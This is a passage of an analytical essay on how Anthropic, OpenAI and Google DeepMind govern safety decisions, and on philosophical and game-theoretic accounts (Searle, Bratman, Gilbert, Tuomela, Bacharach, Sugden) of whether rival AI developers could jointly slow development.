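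Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened its share sale, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The first version, from 2021, referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to charter documents that Willison (2026) found. Neither version mentions catastrophe. In both, the purpose is for Anthropic to develop AI, so a rival's safe success would not obviously fulfil it.

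Anthropic interprets its purpose broadly. Delaware requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their public benefit at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to report annually. In its first report, the *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company judges its progress partly by whether "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law". By that measure, every careful competitor contributes to Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic chose the measure itself and can change it.

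### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

To strengthen the balancing duty, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five members with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains, based on the final prospectus, that a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote for the other three. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Most of Anthropic's outside owners cannot instruct managers to raise profits, as Friedman's owners could, and can only sell their shares.

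The Trust has less power than its four board seats suggest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the S-1, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, so it must act mainly through the directors it picks. Those directors may not get to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board.

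For one of the four seats, the board's nominating committee can also reject the Trust's choice, or block the Trust from removing the seat's holder without cause, and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, KSL reports. If the employees sided with the founders, the founders' three seats and this one would make a majority. This is presumably why Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

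The Trust had not been using all its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that a director the Trust had elected resigned in May 2026, and that the Trust had not filled the seat by early October. This left the board evenly split between the Trust's directors and the others, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties.

The choice of trustees matters a great deal because they choose their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four in office in October as the head of a global health organisation, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, so they may have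 to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous. Shareholders would find it hard to end the Trust, because 凤凰网 reports that doing so takes the votes of 85% of the ordinary shares.

### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper than Anthropic's, under which directors weigh safety against profit. Since the October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has owned about 26% of the business but held the sole power to appoint and remove all of its directors. The California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) also requires the company's charter to tell directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, without taking shareholders' financial interests into account.

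The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker reports that an internal group normally assesses the risks and makes a recommendation, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model. The committee can veto a release, but its members need to know enough about the model in time to do so.

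They also have to be willing to use it. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware gave the Foundation a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not serve on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The chair, Zico Kolter, meets that condition. So does Paul Christiano, who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

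The mission-only rule also doesn't explicitly cover decisions such as lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticizes, so OpenAI's directors could arguably consider profit when deciding whether to oppose a law requiring safety audits. And the mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, is broader than avoiding catastrophe. A director who sincerely believed that people would lose more from delay than from the risk could vote for an early release and comply with the rule.

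OpenAI wrote in *Built to benefit everyone*, its restructuring announcement, that its structure ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". A rule about which of the two to ignore would be needed only if they sometimes diverged.

### Google DeepMind and the limits of legal form

Google DeepMind has no comparable protection. It is part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology, but that Google had ended the talks. Google's best-known ethical promise, the motto "Don't Be Evil", was featured in its 2004 prospectus but was never legally binding, ABC News notes.

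| Developer | Who chooses the directors | How directors may treat profit in a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects four and the co-founders in effect elect three | Weigh it against the public benefit and the people affected |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them | Leave it out |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; the two Google founders have long held most of the votes | Treat it as the goal, with wide discretion over how to reach it |

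This table does not rank how much each developer cares about safety. Demis Hassabis may want safe AI for its own sake as much as anyone at Anthropic, and Alphabet's founders have the votes to back him if they agree. But DeepMind has nothing that would keep Alphabet cautious if Alphabet's leaders changed their minds.

How a company came to have its legal form is better evidence of its aims than the form itself. The mission-only rule was one of 20 concessions that state officials secured from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain, so, like the condition about the Charter, it is weak evidence of what the company wanted. Anthropic set up its Trust voluntarily, and founders who cared only about money and control would have been unlikely to let outsiders choose most of the directors. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and they may also have had a commercial motive, since a reputation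 for responsibility attracts staff and customers. Their 50.1% share is weak evidence of their motives, because founders often keep control when they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

A company can also drop a legal form that has become inconvenient. Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

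Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as suggesting that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company that valued safety only as a means would take that position, but so would one that valued it for its own sake and thought that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. If safety and shareholders' interests conflict, Anthropic's directors may lawfully choose safety and OpenAI's must ignore the cost to shareholders, but nobody can tell from a charter whether they will.

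## What it takes for rivals to act together

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI both take six months longer over their next models than they need to. They might be slowing down together, or each might have its own reasons and merely know that the other is slowing too. The delay is the same either way, but the difference matters when one company finds a reason to speed up. If they were slowing down together, that company is accountable to the other.

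People can want the same thing, and know that they do, without acting together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, two people each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow. That doesn't mean they plan to visit it together, even if each knows about the other's plan. Philosophers disagree about what is missing. John Searle looks for it in each participant's mind, Michael Bratman in the way the participants' plans connect, Margaret Gilbert in a commitment they make together, and Raimo Tuomela in the reasons for which they act.

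### Searle's business school graduates

In 1988 Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that a person takes part in a joint action if she intends to do her part, believes the action can succeed, and believes the others in the group share this belief. Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) gave a counterexample. A class of business school graduates has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, by which people serve society best when they pursue their own gain. Each sets out to get rich, believing this is how he can best help humanity, and knows that his classmates believe the same. They seem to meet all of Tuomela and Miller's conditions, but they are not helping humanity together.

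Searle then changed one detail so that the classmates make a pact on graduation day to help humanity by each pursuing his own interests. They now have a joint project, although each will spend his working life as he would have without the pact.

Developers that race for customers, each believing that its own lead will make AI safer, resemble the class without the pact, because they hope for the same thing without working on it together. But the graduates who made the pact still compete, so rivals could act together without giving up their rivalry. Amodei's "race to the top" could be a joint project if the developers had agreed to run it.

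Searle explains the difference with what he calls a we-intention. Each participant intends to do something "as part of our doing" something larger, and Searle holds that this attitude cannot be reduced to ordinary intentions plus beliefs about other people. He compares picnickers who run to a shelter when it starts to rain with dancers who make the same movements in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers have a we-intention. An alarming incident can likewise make developers act alike without one. If two developers paused because the Hugging Face break-in had frightened them, each would start again when its own fright wore off.

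In Searle's theory, a we-intention exists entirely in one person's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this with someone who thinks "we are pushing the car" while the man beside him is only stretching his calves before a run. Similarly, Amodei could hold back a model as Anthropic's part in what he believes is a common effort while OpenAI is only waiting for a data centre to open. The theory describes Amodei's intention but not what has to hold between him and Altman for the two to act together.

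That gap is the main objection to the theory. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, imagines inmates of three distant institutions who each dream that an angel has ordered them to blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with unknown partners. They escape, plant explosives on the same day and bring the bridge down. Each intended to act as part of a "we", but they did not intentionally destroy the bridge together, because it was pure luck that the partners existed.

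### Bratman's connected plans

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) uses only ordinary intentions to explain what connects people who act together. He gives five conditions for two people to share an intention to travel to Boston. He argues that these conditions are enough for acting together, but leaves open whether people could also act together in some other way.

| Condition | Two people going to Boston | Two developers slowing down |
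|---|---|---|
| Joint content | Each intends that they both go | Each intends that both slow down, as well as slowing down itself |
| Interlocking | Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention | Neither tries to slow the other by sabotage or by cutting off its chips |
| Meshing plans | Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and adjusts to the other | Each works towards limits that both can keep |
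| Interdependence | Other things equal, each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other does | Each stays slow as long as the other does, and no longer |
| Openness | Each has evidence of the other's intention | Each can check what the other means to do |

The interlocking condition excludes what Bratman calls the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together, in which one traveller throws the other into the trunk of the car. Interdependence can arise because the trip would be no fun or impossible alone, or because the travellers promised each other to go. For developers, the most likely source is that one company's caution achieves little while its rival rushes.

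Two travellers can share the intention to make a trip even if one is going to a wedding and the other to a job interview. Likewise, Anthropic and OpenAI could both want a slowdown even if Anthropic feared losing control of its models and OpenAI feared lawsuits. But a developer that joined a slowdown only to hold its rival back, while secretly preparing to overtake it, would hardly be sharing a goal.

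Bratman's 1992 paper "Shared Cooperative Activity" sets a higher standard. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists three features of such activity, which are mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Commitment to mutual support means that each would help the other with an unexpected problem in at least some circumstances. With this commitment, Anthropic would share a method or wait a little longer if OpenAI found a fault it could not fix.

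The parties have to keep responding to each other while they act. Bratman calls it "pre-packaged cooperation" when people settle their roles in advance and then carry them out without further contact. Two developers that negotiated a cap on training and then obeyed it separately would be an example. They might have cooperated fully in drafting the cap, but they would not be cooperating in Bratman's stronger sense while they kept to it. That may be enough for safety if the cap is good, but it leaves them badly prepared for a danger they did not foresee.

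On this view, rivals can cooperate while competing, because their plans need to mesh only down to a certain level. Chess players cooperate by following the rules and taking turns, but neither intends their plans for winning to fit together. AI developers differ from chess players in that they compete largely on how fast their models improve, so an agreement about pace would restrict the main thing they compete on.

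Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, object that Bratman's basic conditions also cover cases where people don't act together. Suppose two people find a valuable resource. If both offer to share, they get 2 each. If one demands everything and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0, and if both fight, they get −5 each. If everyone knows that the first person always demands and the second always backs down, each has fitted his intention to the other's, and both intentions bring about the outcome. Yet nobody would say that they divided the resource together. A weak developer that stays out of a market because the leader would crush it is in much the same position. Bratman can exclude such cases by requiring responsiveness and mutual support, but Gold and Sugden reply that these requirements rely on the everyday idea of cooperation that he set out to explain. They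 propose looking instead at how people reason when they ask what "we" should do.

J. David Velleman raised a different difficulty. A person can intend only what is up to her to settle, and OpenAI's pace is not up to Anthropic. Each company could instead intend to slow down if the other does. But those two intentions are consistent with both companies slowing down and with both racing, so it is unclear that they settle anything. Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend on what they can reasonably predict, just as someone who has seen a good forecast can intend to sunbathe this afternoon. If he is right, whether Anthropic can intend a joint slowdown depends on how good its evidence about OpenAI is. Outside evaluators working inside both companies would improve that evidence.

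### Gilbert's joint commitments

Bratman's travellers are irrational if they intend to go together and then sabotage the trip, but they do not necessarily wrong each other. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks this leaves out something essential. In her example, Marta and José are walking to the bank and José stops halfway. Marta has a standing to demand that he walk on, and to rebuke him, that a bystander lacks. José also needs Marta's agreement to leave without fault, and cannot just announce that he is going home.

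Gilbert explains both facts by a joint commitment. People create one when they each openly express their readiness for it and all of them know that the others have too. Since they made the commitment together, each can demand that the others keep it, and none can cancel it alone. If OpenAI broke off a slowdown to which it and Anthropic were jointly committed, a newspaper could call the decision reckless, but Anthropic could also complain that OpenAI owed it the slowdown.

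The obligations Gilbert has in mind are not moral ones. Two burglars owe it to each other to do their parts in the burglary, even though neither ought to go through with it. She thinks such obligations arise even under coercion, which a review of her 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls perhaps her "most startling claim". If she is right, two developers that a government had coerced into slowing down together would still owe it to each other to slow down.

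Parties can also agree to act together only for as long as each wants to. For example, if Patty meets Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk together "as long as that suits them both", Patty may stop when she likes. If two AI companies slowed development on those terms, they would be acting jointly while the slowdown lasted, but neither could rebuke the other for ending it. Developers that worry about falling behind will want such terms, but the easier it is to leave, the less the commitment adds to what each would have done anyway.

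Gilbert also notes that saying "I can't go on" is useful because people accept incapacity as a reason to stop without permission. The claim can be honest or dishonest. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't is also a claim of incapacity. If a developer said its investors left it no choice, its partners would have to decide whether it really could not continue or simply preferred not to.

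Many philosophers think the rule against leaving without the others' permission is too strict. If a third company were about to release something dangerous, it would be odd for Anthropic to need OpenAI's permission before changing course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker rule under which any participant can revise the plan when circumstances change, and the others must go along unless they think a mistake has been made. Critics also suspect that Gilbert's theory is circular. Expressing readiness to one another already looks like something people do together, so it may presuppose the joint commitment it is supposed to create.

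Bratman accepts that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he traces them to ordinary morality. In his view, someone who deliberately leads others to expect him to do something should normally do it. Developers could take on such obligations by separately giving each other assurances, without any joint commitment.

### Tuomela's we-mode

Tuomela later moved away from the account that Searle had criticized. In *The Philosophy of Sociality* (2007), he distinguishes acting in the "I-mode", as a private person for private reasons, from acting in the "we-mode", as a group member for the group's reason. People's private reasons can coincide without becoming a group reason. In the we-mode, all participants share the reason, and the goal counts as achieved for one only if it does for all, so Francis and Charles could not have wanted Milan in this way.

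A developer that holds back a finished model because its rivals are waiting too, and so it loses little by waiting, is acting in the I-mode. It is acting in the we-mode if it holds the model back because the model does not meet a standard the developers have accepted in common, and not merely because it fears a penalty for breaking that standard.

Acting in the I-mode need not be selfish. Tuomela allows for a "pro-group I-mode", in which a person privately decides to work for a group's benefit. A company that valued safety for its own sake and slowed down on its own judgment would still be acting in this mode. It might be more admirable than a company that slowed down under an agreement, but it would not be acting jointly with other companies.

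Critics of the view that joint action requires shared reasons point to legislatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that representatives of rival parties pass laws together even when each side finds the other's motives unacceptable. They still seem to be acting together, and developers with equally incompatible motives might do the same. Tuomela's standard is more plausible for an especially close kind of joint action than for all joint action.

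### Why a shared final end is not required

None of these accounts requires the parties to share a final end. Searle's graduates need a collective goal, but he does not ask whether they want it for its own sake. Bratman's travellers must treat the trip as "a common standard of success", but a trip is usually a means to something else, as slowing AI development would be. Gilbert requires the least. Even if Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank and José plans to complain about his knee, getting to the bank is still their collective goal because they are jointly committed to it. Two chief executives could likewise be jointly committed to a slowdown even if each hoped it would collapse.

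Tuomela's account comes closest to requiring a shared final end, because the we-mode requires a shared reason as well as a shared goal. If the developers' shared reason were to avert a catastrophe for the sake of the people it would harm, they would share the safety goal as a final end. But a group's reason can also be instrumental. The developers could act wholeheartedly as an industry to prevent regulation, each counting the industry's success as its own.

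People can share a final end without acting together. Two companies that both wanted safe AI, regardless of who built it, could each slow down without forming a common plan. Despite their good motives, they might still duplicate each other's research or stop at different times.

Developers' reasons for joining a slowdown matter most for how it ends. If Anthropic joined because it feared its models and OpenAI because it feared lawsuits, a law that shielded developers from liability would remove OpenAI's reason but not Anthropic's. Bratman thinks a shared plan is somewhat stable in itself, because rational people don't reconsider their plans without new information. But this offers little protection in an industry where a rival's new model can provide new information every few weeks.

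A joint commitment is meant to last longer. It does not change the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, but on Gilbert's view it gives a developer a reason to be careful, and the developer's own desires are not enough to outweigh that reason. So parties without a common final end could in principle partly make up for its absence by binding themselves to each other. Whether a company would act on such a reason when it could gain by rushing is an empirical question that her theory does not answer.

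### What the leaders committed themselves to in September 2026

The chief executives' exchange of September 12 looked like a joint decision. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories came out for a slower pace within nine hours, and describes their new position as safety over growth "even at a cost". But Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quotes more cautious statements from Amodei, Altman and Musk.

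The three statements that Brewster quotes are opinions that the industry should slow down. Agreeing *that* it should is different from agreeing *to* do it. A smoker, for example, can agree with his doctor that he must give up cigarettes without having decided to do so.

The word "we" does not settle the matter either. Ludwig points out that "we sang the national anthem" can mean that each person sang it or that they sang it together. Altman's "we need to pace the frontier" has the same two readings. Amodei and Altman may have had a we-intention in Searle's sense, but their sentences would be equally natural without one.

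By Bratman's conditions, the exchange fell short of a shared intention to slow down. The statements were public, which helps with openness, but they expressed an opinion, not an intention. Bratman expects plans to start out partial, and people who share an intention can still have to bargain over how to carry it out, so the lack of detail matters less than whether the companies then began to fit their plans together. OpenAI's statement that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind is some evidence that they did, though companies can collaborate on safety without agreeing to a common limit on speed.

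Interdependence is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, which fits Bratman's condition quite well. But Pachocki had promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, and Altman said the company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Those promises are more demanding than one that depends on what rivals do, but they describe something OpenAI would do by itself.

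Gilbert's theory allows a joint commitment without a contract, but whether Altman's public reply to a public call created one depends on what the two men expressed readiness for. If OpenAI had doubled its pace in October, Amodei could have accused Altman of inconsistency, but so could anyone who had read the post. The words quoted did not give Anthropic a special claim to OpenAI's restraint, or require either company to ask the other before speeding up.

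The companies came closer to acting together with their promises about outside evaluators. Both promised something definite, and Altman made his promise the day Amodei's essay was published. But Amodei had already committed Anthropic regardless of what its rivals did, so he was not offering an exchange that Altman could accept. Each company seems to have made its own promise, which it could withdraw without the other's consent. Each may still have a moral duty to keep its word to the people it led to expect outside scrutiny.

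Gilbert thinks people can be jointly committed to a belief as well as to a goal, and the exchange may have created only the weaker commitment, to a belief. If Amodei and Altman became jointly committed to the view that AI development should slow down, either could rebuke the other for telling Congress that it didn't need to. That would limit what they said about the pace of development but not the pace itself. They may also have deliberately avoided firmer language, because agreements between competitors can be illegal.

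There is little sign of Tuomela's we-mode. Amodei recommended coordination partly because it would not sacrifice commercial advantage, a reason each company could accept privately. When Altman said in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest", he could have meant the interest of a group or just that of each company in it. It is also unclear whether the leaders would have been acting for the American developers, the developers of all democratic countries, or every frontier developer including the Chinese ones. These groups would not have the same reasons for slowing down.

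The employees' statement in July is a better example of rivals acting together, because each signature contributed to one request. The signers did not need to have the same reasons, which fits Bratman's account. But their joint action ended once they made the request, and signing did not oblige any of them to work more slowly.

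## Group identification and reasoning as a team

A developer that has promised a rival to be careful still decides alone whether to keep the promise. Some economists and philosophers think people can also decide as members of a group, which they call team reasoning. Someone who reasons this way asks "What should we do?", works out which combination of actions would be best for the group, and does her part in it. Team reasoning begins with group identification, which Gold and Sugden define as thinking of a group one belongs to as a single agent with a single objective.

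Two of the most developed theories of team reasoning come from the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. In *Beyond Individual Choice*, Bacharach (2006) wanted to explain why people sometimes cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and how they coordinate in some very simple games. Standard game theory does not straightforwardly explain either. Bacharach died before finishing the book, and Gold and Sugden edited it.

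### The Hi-Lo game

Suppose two developers must each choose a format for reporting safety incidents, without consulting each other. Format A is better than format B, but either is useful only if both developers choose it.

| | Second developer chooses A | Second developer chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First developer chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. The players' interests don't conflict, so neither can gain by cheating. People find such games easy, and 54 of the 56 Dutch students who played one in an experiment chose the better option. But standard game theory can't explain why that choice is rational.

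In the standard theory, each player does what is best for itself given what it expects the other to do. The first developer should choose A if it expects the second to choose A. But the second will choose A only if it expects the first to, so the first has to ask what the second expects of it, and so on without end. If each expected the other to choose B, B would be the right choice for both. Both know that A would be better for both, but this doesn't give either a reason to expect the other to choose it.

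One reply is that a developer with no idea what the other will do should treat the other's choice as a coin toss. Choosing A then brings an average payoff of 1, and choosing B only 0.5. Gold and Sugden agree that assumptions like this lead to A, but find it unsatisfactory to assume imperfect rationality to explain how people solve such an easy problem.

The puzzle disappears if the developers ask what they should do together. Both choosing A is the best of the four combinations, so each should choose A. Neither has to predict the other's choice.

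Altruism would not have helped, because the two payoffs in each cell are already equal. A developer that cared about its rival as much as about itself would face the same problem. Two parties can therefore share an end completely and still each lack an individual reason to pursue it in the best way.

### What prompts people to think as a group

Bacharach thought that whether people identify with a group depends on how they frame their situation, meaning the concepts they use to think about it. According to Gold and Sugden's *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), he expected people to think in terms of "we" when they notice a common interest that none of them can secure alone. More exactly, he looked for games in which players can each do what is best for themselves, given what the others do, and still end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Hi-Lo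 and the prisoner's dilemma both have this feature.

In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the risk of a double-cross works against group identification. A developer might compare the payoffs when both are careful (3 each) with those when both rush (1 each), and see a problem for the two of them to solve. Or it might notice that its rival could double-cross it, leaving it with −4, and see its rival as an opponent. Bacharach compared these two ways of seeing the game to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. An incident that alarmed the whole industry might draw attention to the common interest, while a rival's surprise release might draw attention to the risk of a double-cross.

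He used this idea to explain why 40 to 50% of people typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously and for money. It also fits the fact that some people find cooperating obviously rational while others think the same of defecting.

One person can also change how another sees a situation. In notes for an unwritten chapter, Bacharach gave the example of asking "Would you like to dance?", which makes the other person think of something the two could do together. Amodei's essay may have affected Altman in this way even if it didn't commit either of them to anything. But some readers took the essay for a leader's attempt to protect its lead, and they would have seen a competition rather than something the developers could do together.

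### What changes if developers value each other's gains

Sharing an end might change what the developers want, how they reason, or both. The illustrative payoff table, in which two developers each choose to be careful or to rush, can show these changes separately.

Suppose first that each developer comes to value the average of the two payoffs, so that a gain to its rival counts as much as a gain to itself. It still reasons as an individual. Both developers now attach the same value to each outcome:

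| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **A rushes** | 0 | 1 |

The developers are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because one that overtook a careful rival would lower the average from 3 to 0. They are now in an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to. The best-known example is the stag hunt, from a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing.

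If A assigns probability *p* to B being careful, being careful is worth 3*p* to A and rushing is worth 1 − *p*, so being careful is better if *p* is more than 1/4. This is a big improvement on the original payoffs, with which A did better by rushing however much it trusted B.

But if each developer expects the other to rush, each does better by rushing, getting 1 instead of 0. Joint rushing is therefore still an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own action. Gold and Sugden make the same point with a prisoner's dilemma that becomes a version of Hi-Lo once both players value the average. Distrust can therefore keep two companies racing even if both want AI to be safe no matter who builds it.

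The temptation to cheat can disappear even if developers value each other's gains less than their own. With these payoffs, a developer that gives its rival's gains more than a seventh of the weight of its own would rather be careful alongside a careful rival than overtake it. But it would need more trust in its rival than if it weighted both companies' gains equally. At half weight, it would be careful only if it thought its rival at least 58% likely to be careful, compared with 25% at equal weight.

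The risk that both developers rush depends on what happens when only one is careful. Suppose the careful developer then lost only 1 instead of 4, perhaps because its caution made a catastrophe much less likely. The average payoff would be 1.5, compared with 1 when both rush. A developer that valued the average would be careful whatever its rival did, so changing payoffs in this way would be enough to solve the problem. People who agree completely about ends can therefore disagree about whether a company should slow down alone, because they disagree about whether its caution would make the world safer or just put a more reckless company in front.

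### What changes if developers reason as a team

Now suppose that both developers identify with the pair, and both know it. Each looks for the best combination in the table of averages, finds that it is for both to be careful, and does its part. They no longer need to worry about the equilibrium in which both rush, just as they had no trouble choosing format A.

Rivals will rarely be so sure of each other. For such cases, Bacharach proposed "circumspect team reasoning", in which group members allow for the chance that others don't identify with the group. Suppose each developer has an independent probability *w* of identifying with the pair. A developer that doesn't identify rushes, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. One that does identify knows *w* but not whether its rival identifies too, so it asks which policy would be best for the pair if every developer that identifies followed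 it.

If identifiers are careful, both are careful with probability *w*², and the average payoff is then 3. Exactly one is careful with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and the average is 0. Both rush with probability (1 − *w*)², and the average is 1. The expected average payoff is therefore 3*w*² + (1 − *w*)², or 4*w*² − 2*w* + 1. If identifiers rush instead, everyone rushes and the average is 1. So having identifiers be careful is best for the pair only if *w* is more than 1/2.

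| Chance that each developer identifies | Both careful | Only one careful | Both rush | Average payoff if identifiers are careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 42% | 49% | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 1.96 |

These figures illustrate the theory and are not estimates for real developers. At 0.8, a developer that identifies with the pair should be careful. At 0.3, it should rush for the pair's sake, because its rival would usually be rushing and its caution would be wasted.

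A developer needs more confidence in its rival to be careful as a member of a team (1/2) than as an individual who values the average (1/4), because the individual takes its rival's behaviour as given, while the team reasoner chooses a policy that its rival will also follow if it identifies with the team. Suppose a developer values the average and thinks its rival has a 0.3 chance of being careful. Being careful is then worth 0.9 to it and rushing is worth 0.7, so it is careful. But if each developer has a 0.3 chance of valuing the average, and rushes otherwise, the pair gets 0.76 on average, less than the 1 they would get if both always rushed. Neither can improve this result by changing only its own behaviour, so they are stuck in a mixture of caution and rushing that a team would avoid by always rushing.

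*Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold, 2014) describes a general result that Bacharach proved by comparing team reasoners with "benefactors", who adopt the group's payoffs but still reason as individuals. The best policy for a team is always an equilibrium among benefactors, but benefactors can also have worse equilibria.

The threshold of 1/2 also depends on the assumption that the developers identify independently. If they always identified together or not at all, neither would ever be careful alone. The policy would then be worth 3*w* + (1 − *w*), or 1 + 2*w*, which is better than joint rushing whenever *w* is above zero. When *w* is 0.3, it would be worth 1.6 instead of 0.76. An event or public appeal that reached all the leading developers at once could therefore do more good than private persuasion that was just as effective with each of them.

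### Sugden's condition of assurance

Even when *w* is 0.8, in about a third of cases one developer is careful while the other rushes, and the careful one gets −4. Bacharach accepted this risk. If a developer lost only 1 by being careful alone, his team reasoner would be careful even when it was almost certain that its rival would rush, because the pair would still do better than if both rushed.

Sugden thinks this asks too much. He sees team reasoning as a way for people to cooperate to their mutual advantage, and it should not leave anyone worse off. In the theory set out in *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), people act as team members only if they have assurance that the others have endorsed the same way of reasoning. He does not think anyone is obliged to endorse it.

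Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force once enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies commits itself at once, but doesn't have to do anything until enough others have ratified. Assurance could come from public commitments or from long experience. For example, people who live where strangers usually help each other with directions have reason to expect help when they are lost. By September 2026, AI developers had made public statements about pacing, but they had little experience of one another holding back when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

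Sugden's team reasoner can look like a developer that cooperates only out of self-interest, because both refuse to slow down alone. But once a rival has convincingly slowed down, the self-interested developer would rush, because under the original payoffs it gets 4 for rushing and 3 for being careful. The team reasoner would be careful. A company's refusal to slow down alone is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than what it does when it is sure its rivals are holding back and it could profit by speeding up.

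The two theories also differ on whether a team member holds the group's goal as a final end. In Bacharach's theory, someone who identifies with a group adopts its goal and pursues it even if some other members do not. In Sugden's, a member recognises the goal as the group's and is ready to do her part, but need not want to pursue it if the others don't reciprocate. A team of Sugden's kind could slow AI development even if none of its members cared enough about safety to act alone. However, it would be fragile, because a single ambiguous incident could destroy the members' assurance that the others would do their part.

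Bacharach's approach gains more than requiring full assurance when trust is good but imperfect. At *w* = 0.8, his identifiers average 1.96, while developers that required it would rush and get 1. But a developer that had been exploited once or twice might stop identifying, which would lower *w*.

A further problem is what entitles team reasoners to count on each other. Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, argues that if team reasoning is really distinct from individual reasoning, then a team reasoner's belief that the others are also team reasoning must be rational without being based on evidence. Such a belief would be strange, and imprudent to hold about a competitor.

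One answer is that evidence of how a rival reasons can be useful even when evidence that it is rational is not. In Hi-Lo, a developer that knows only that its rival is rational cannot tell which format the rival will choose, but it can if it learns that the rival identifies with the pair. On this view, developers may base their trust on evidence, though it is much harder to find out how a competitor thinks than how much computing power it is using.

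### Is team reasoning more than altruism and trust?

The game theorist Ken Binmore thought that anyone who recommends cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma has produced "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". In his view, the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so a developer that chooses to be careful must have valued being careful more than the payoff table shows, and was never in a prisoner's dilemma.

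Gold and Sugden reply that the payoffs represent what each player wants to achieve as an individual. They agree with Binmore that a player who thinks as an individual should defect. But a player who thinks as a member of the pair pursues the pair's objective, which the original payoffs don't describe. Binmore's argument depends on the assumption that only individuals can be agents, which is the point in dispute.

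A more moderate sceptic might allow that developers sometimes look like a team but explain this by altruism and trust. If they care about each other's results and expect each other to be careful, they will both be careful without any special kind of reasoning. With the payoffs used here, the different kinds of developer would act as follows:

| How the developer decides | If the rival is sure to be careful | If it is unsure | If the rival is sure to rush |
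|---|---|---|---|
| Values its own payoff | Rushes | Rushes | Rushes |
| Values the average but reasons alone | Is careful | Is careful if *p* is above 1/4 | Rushes |
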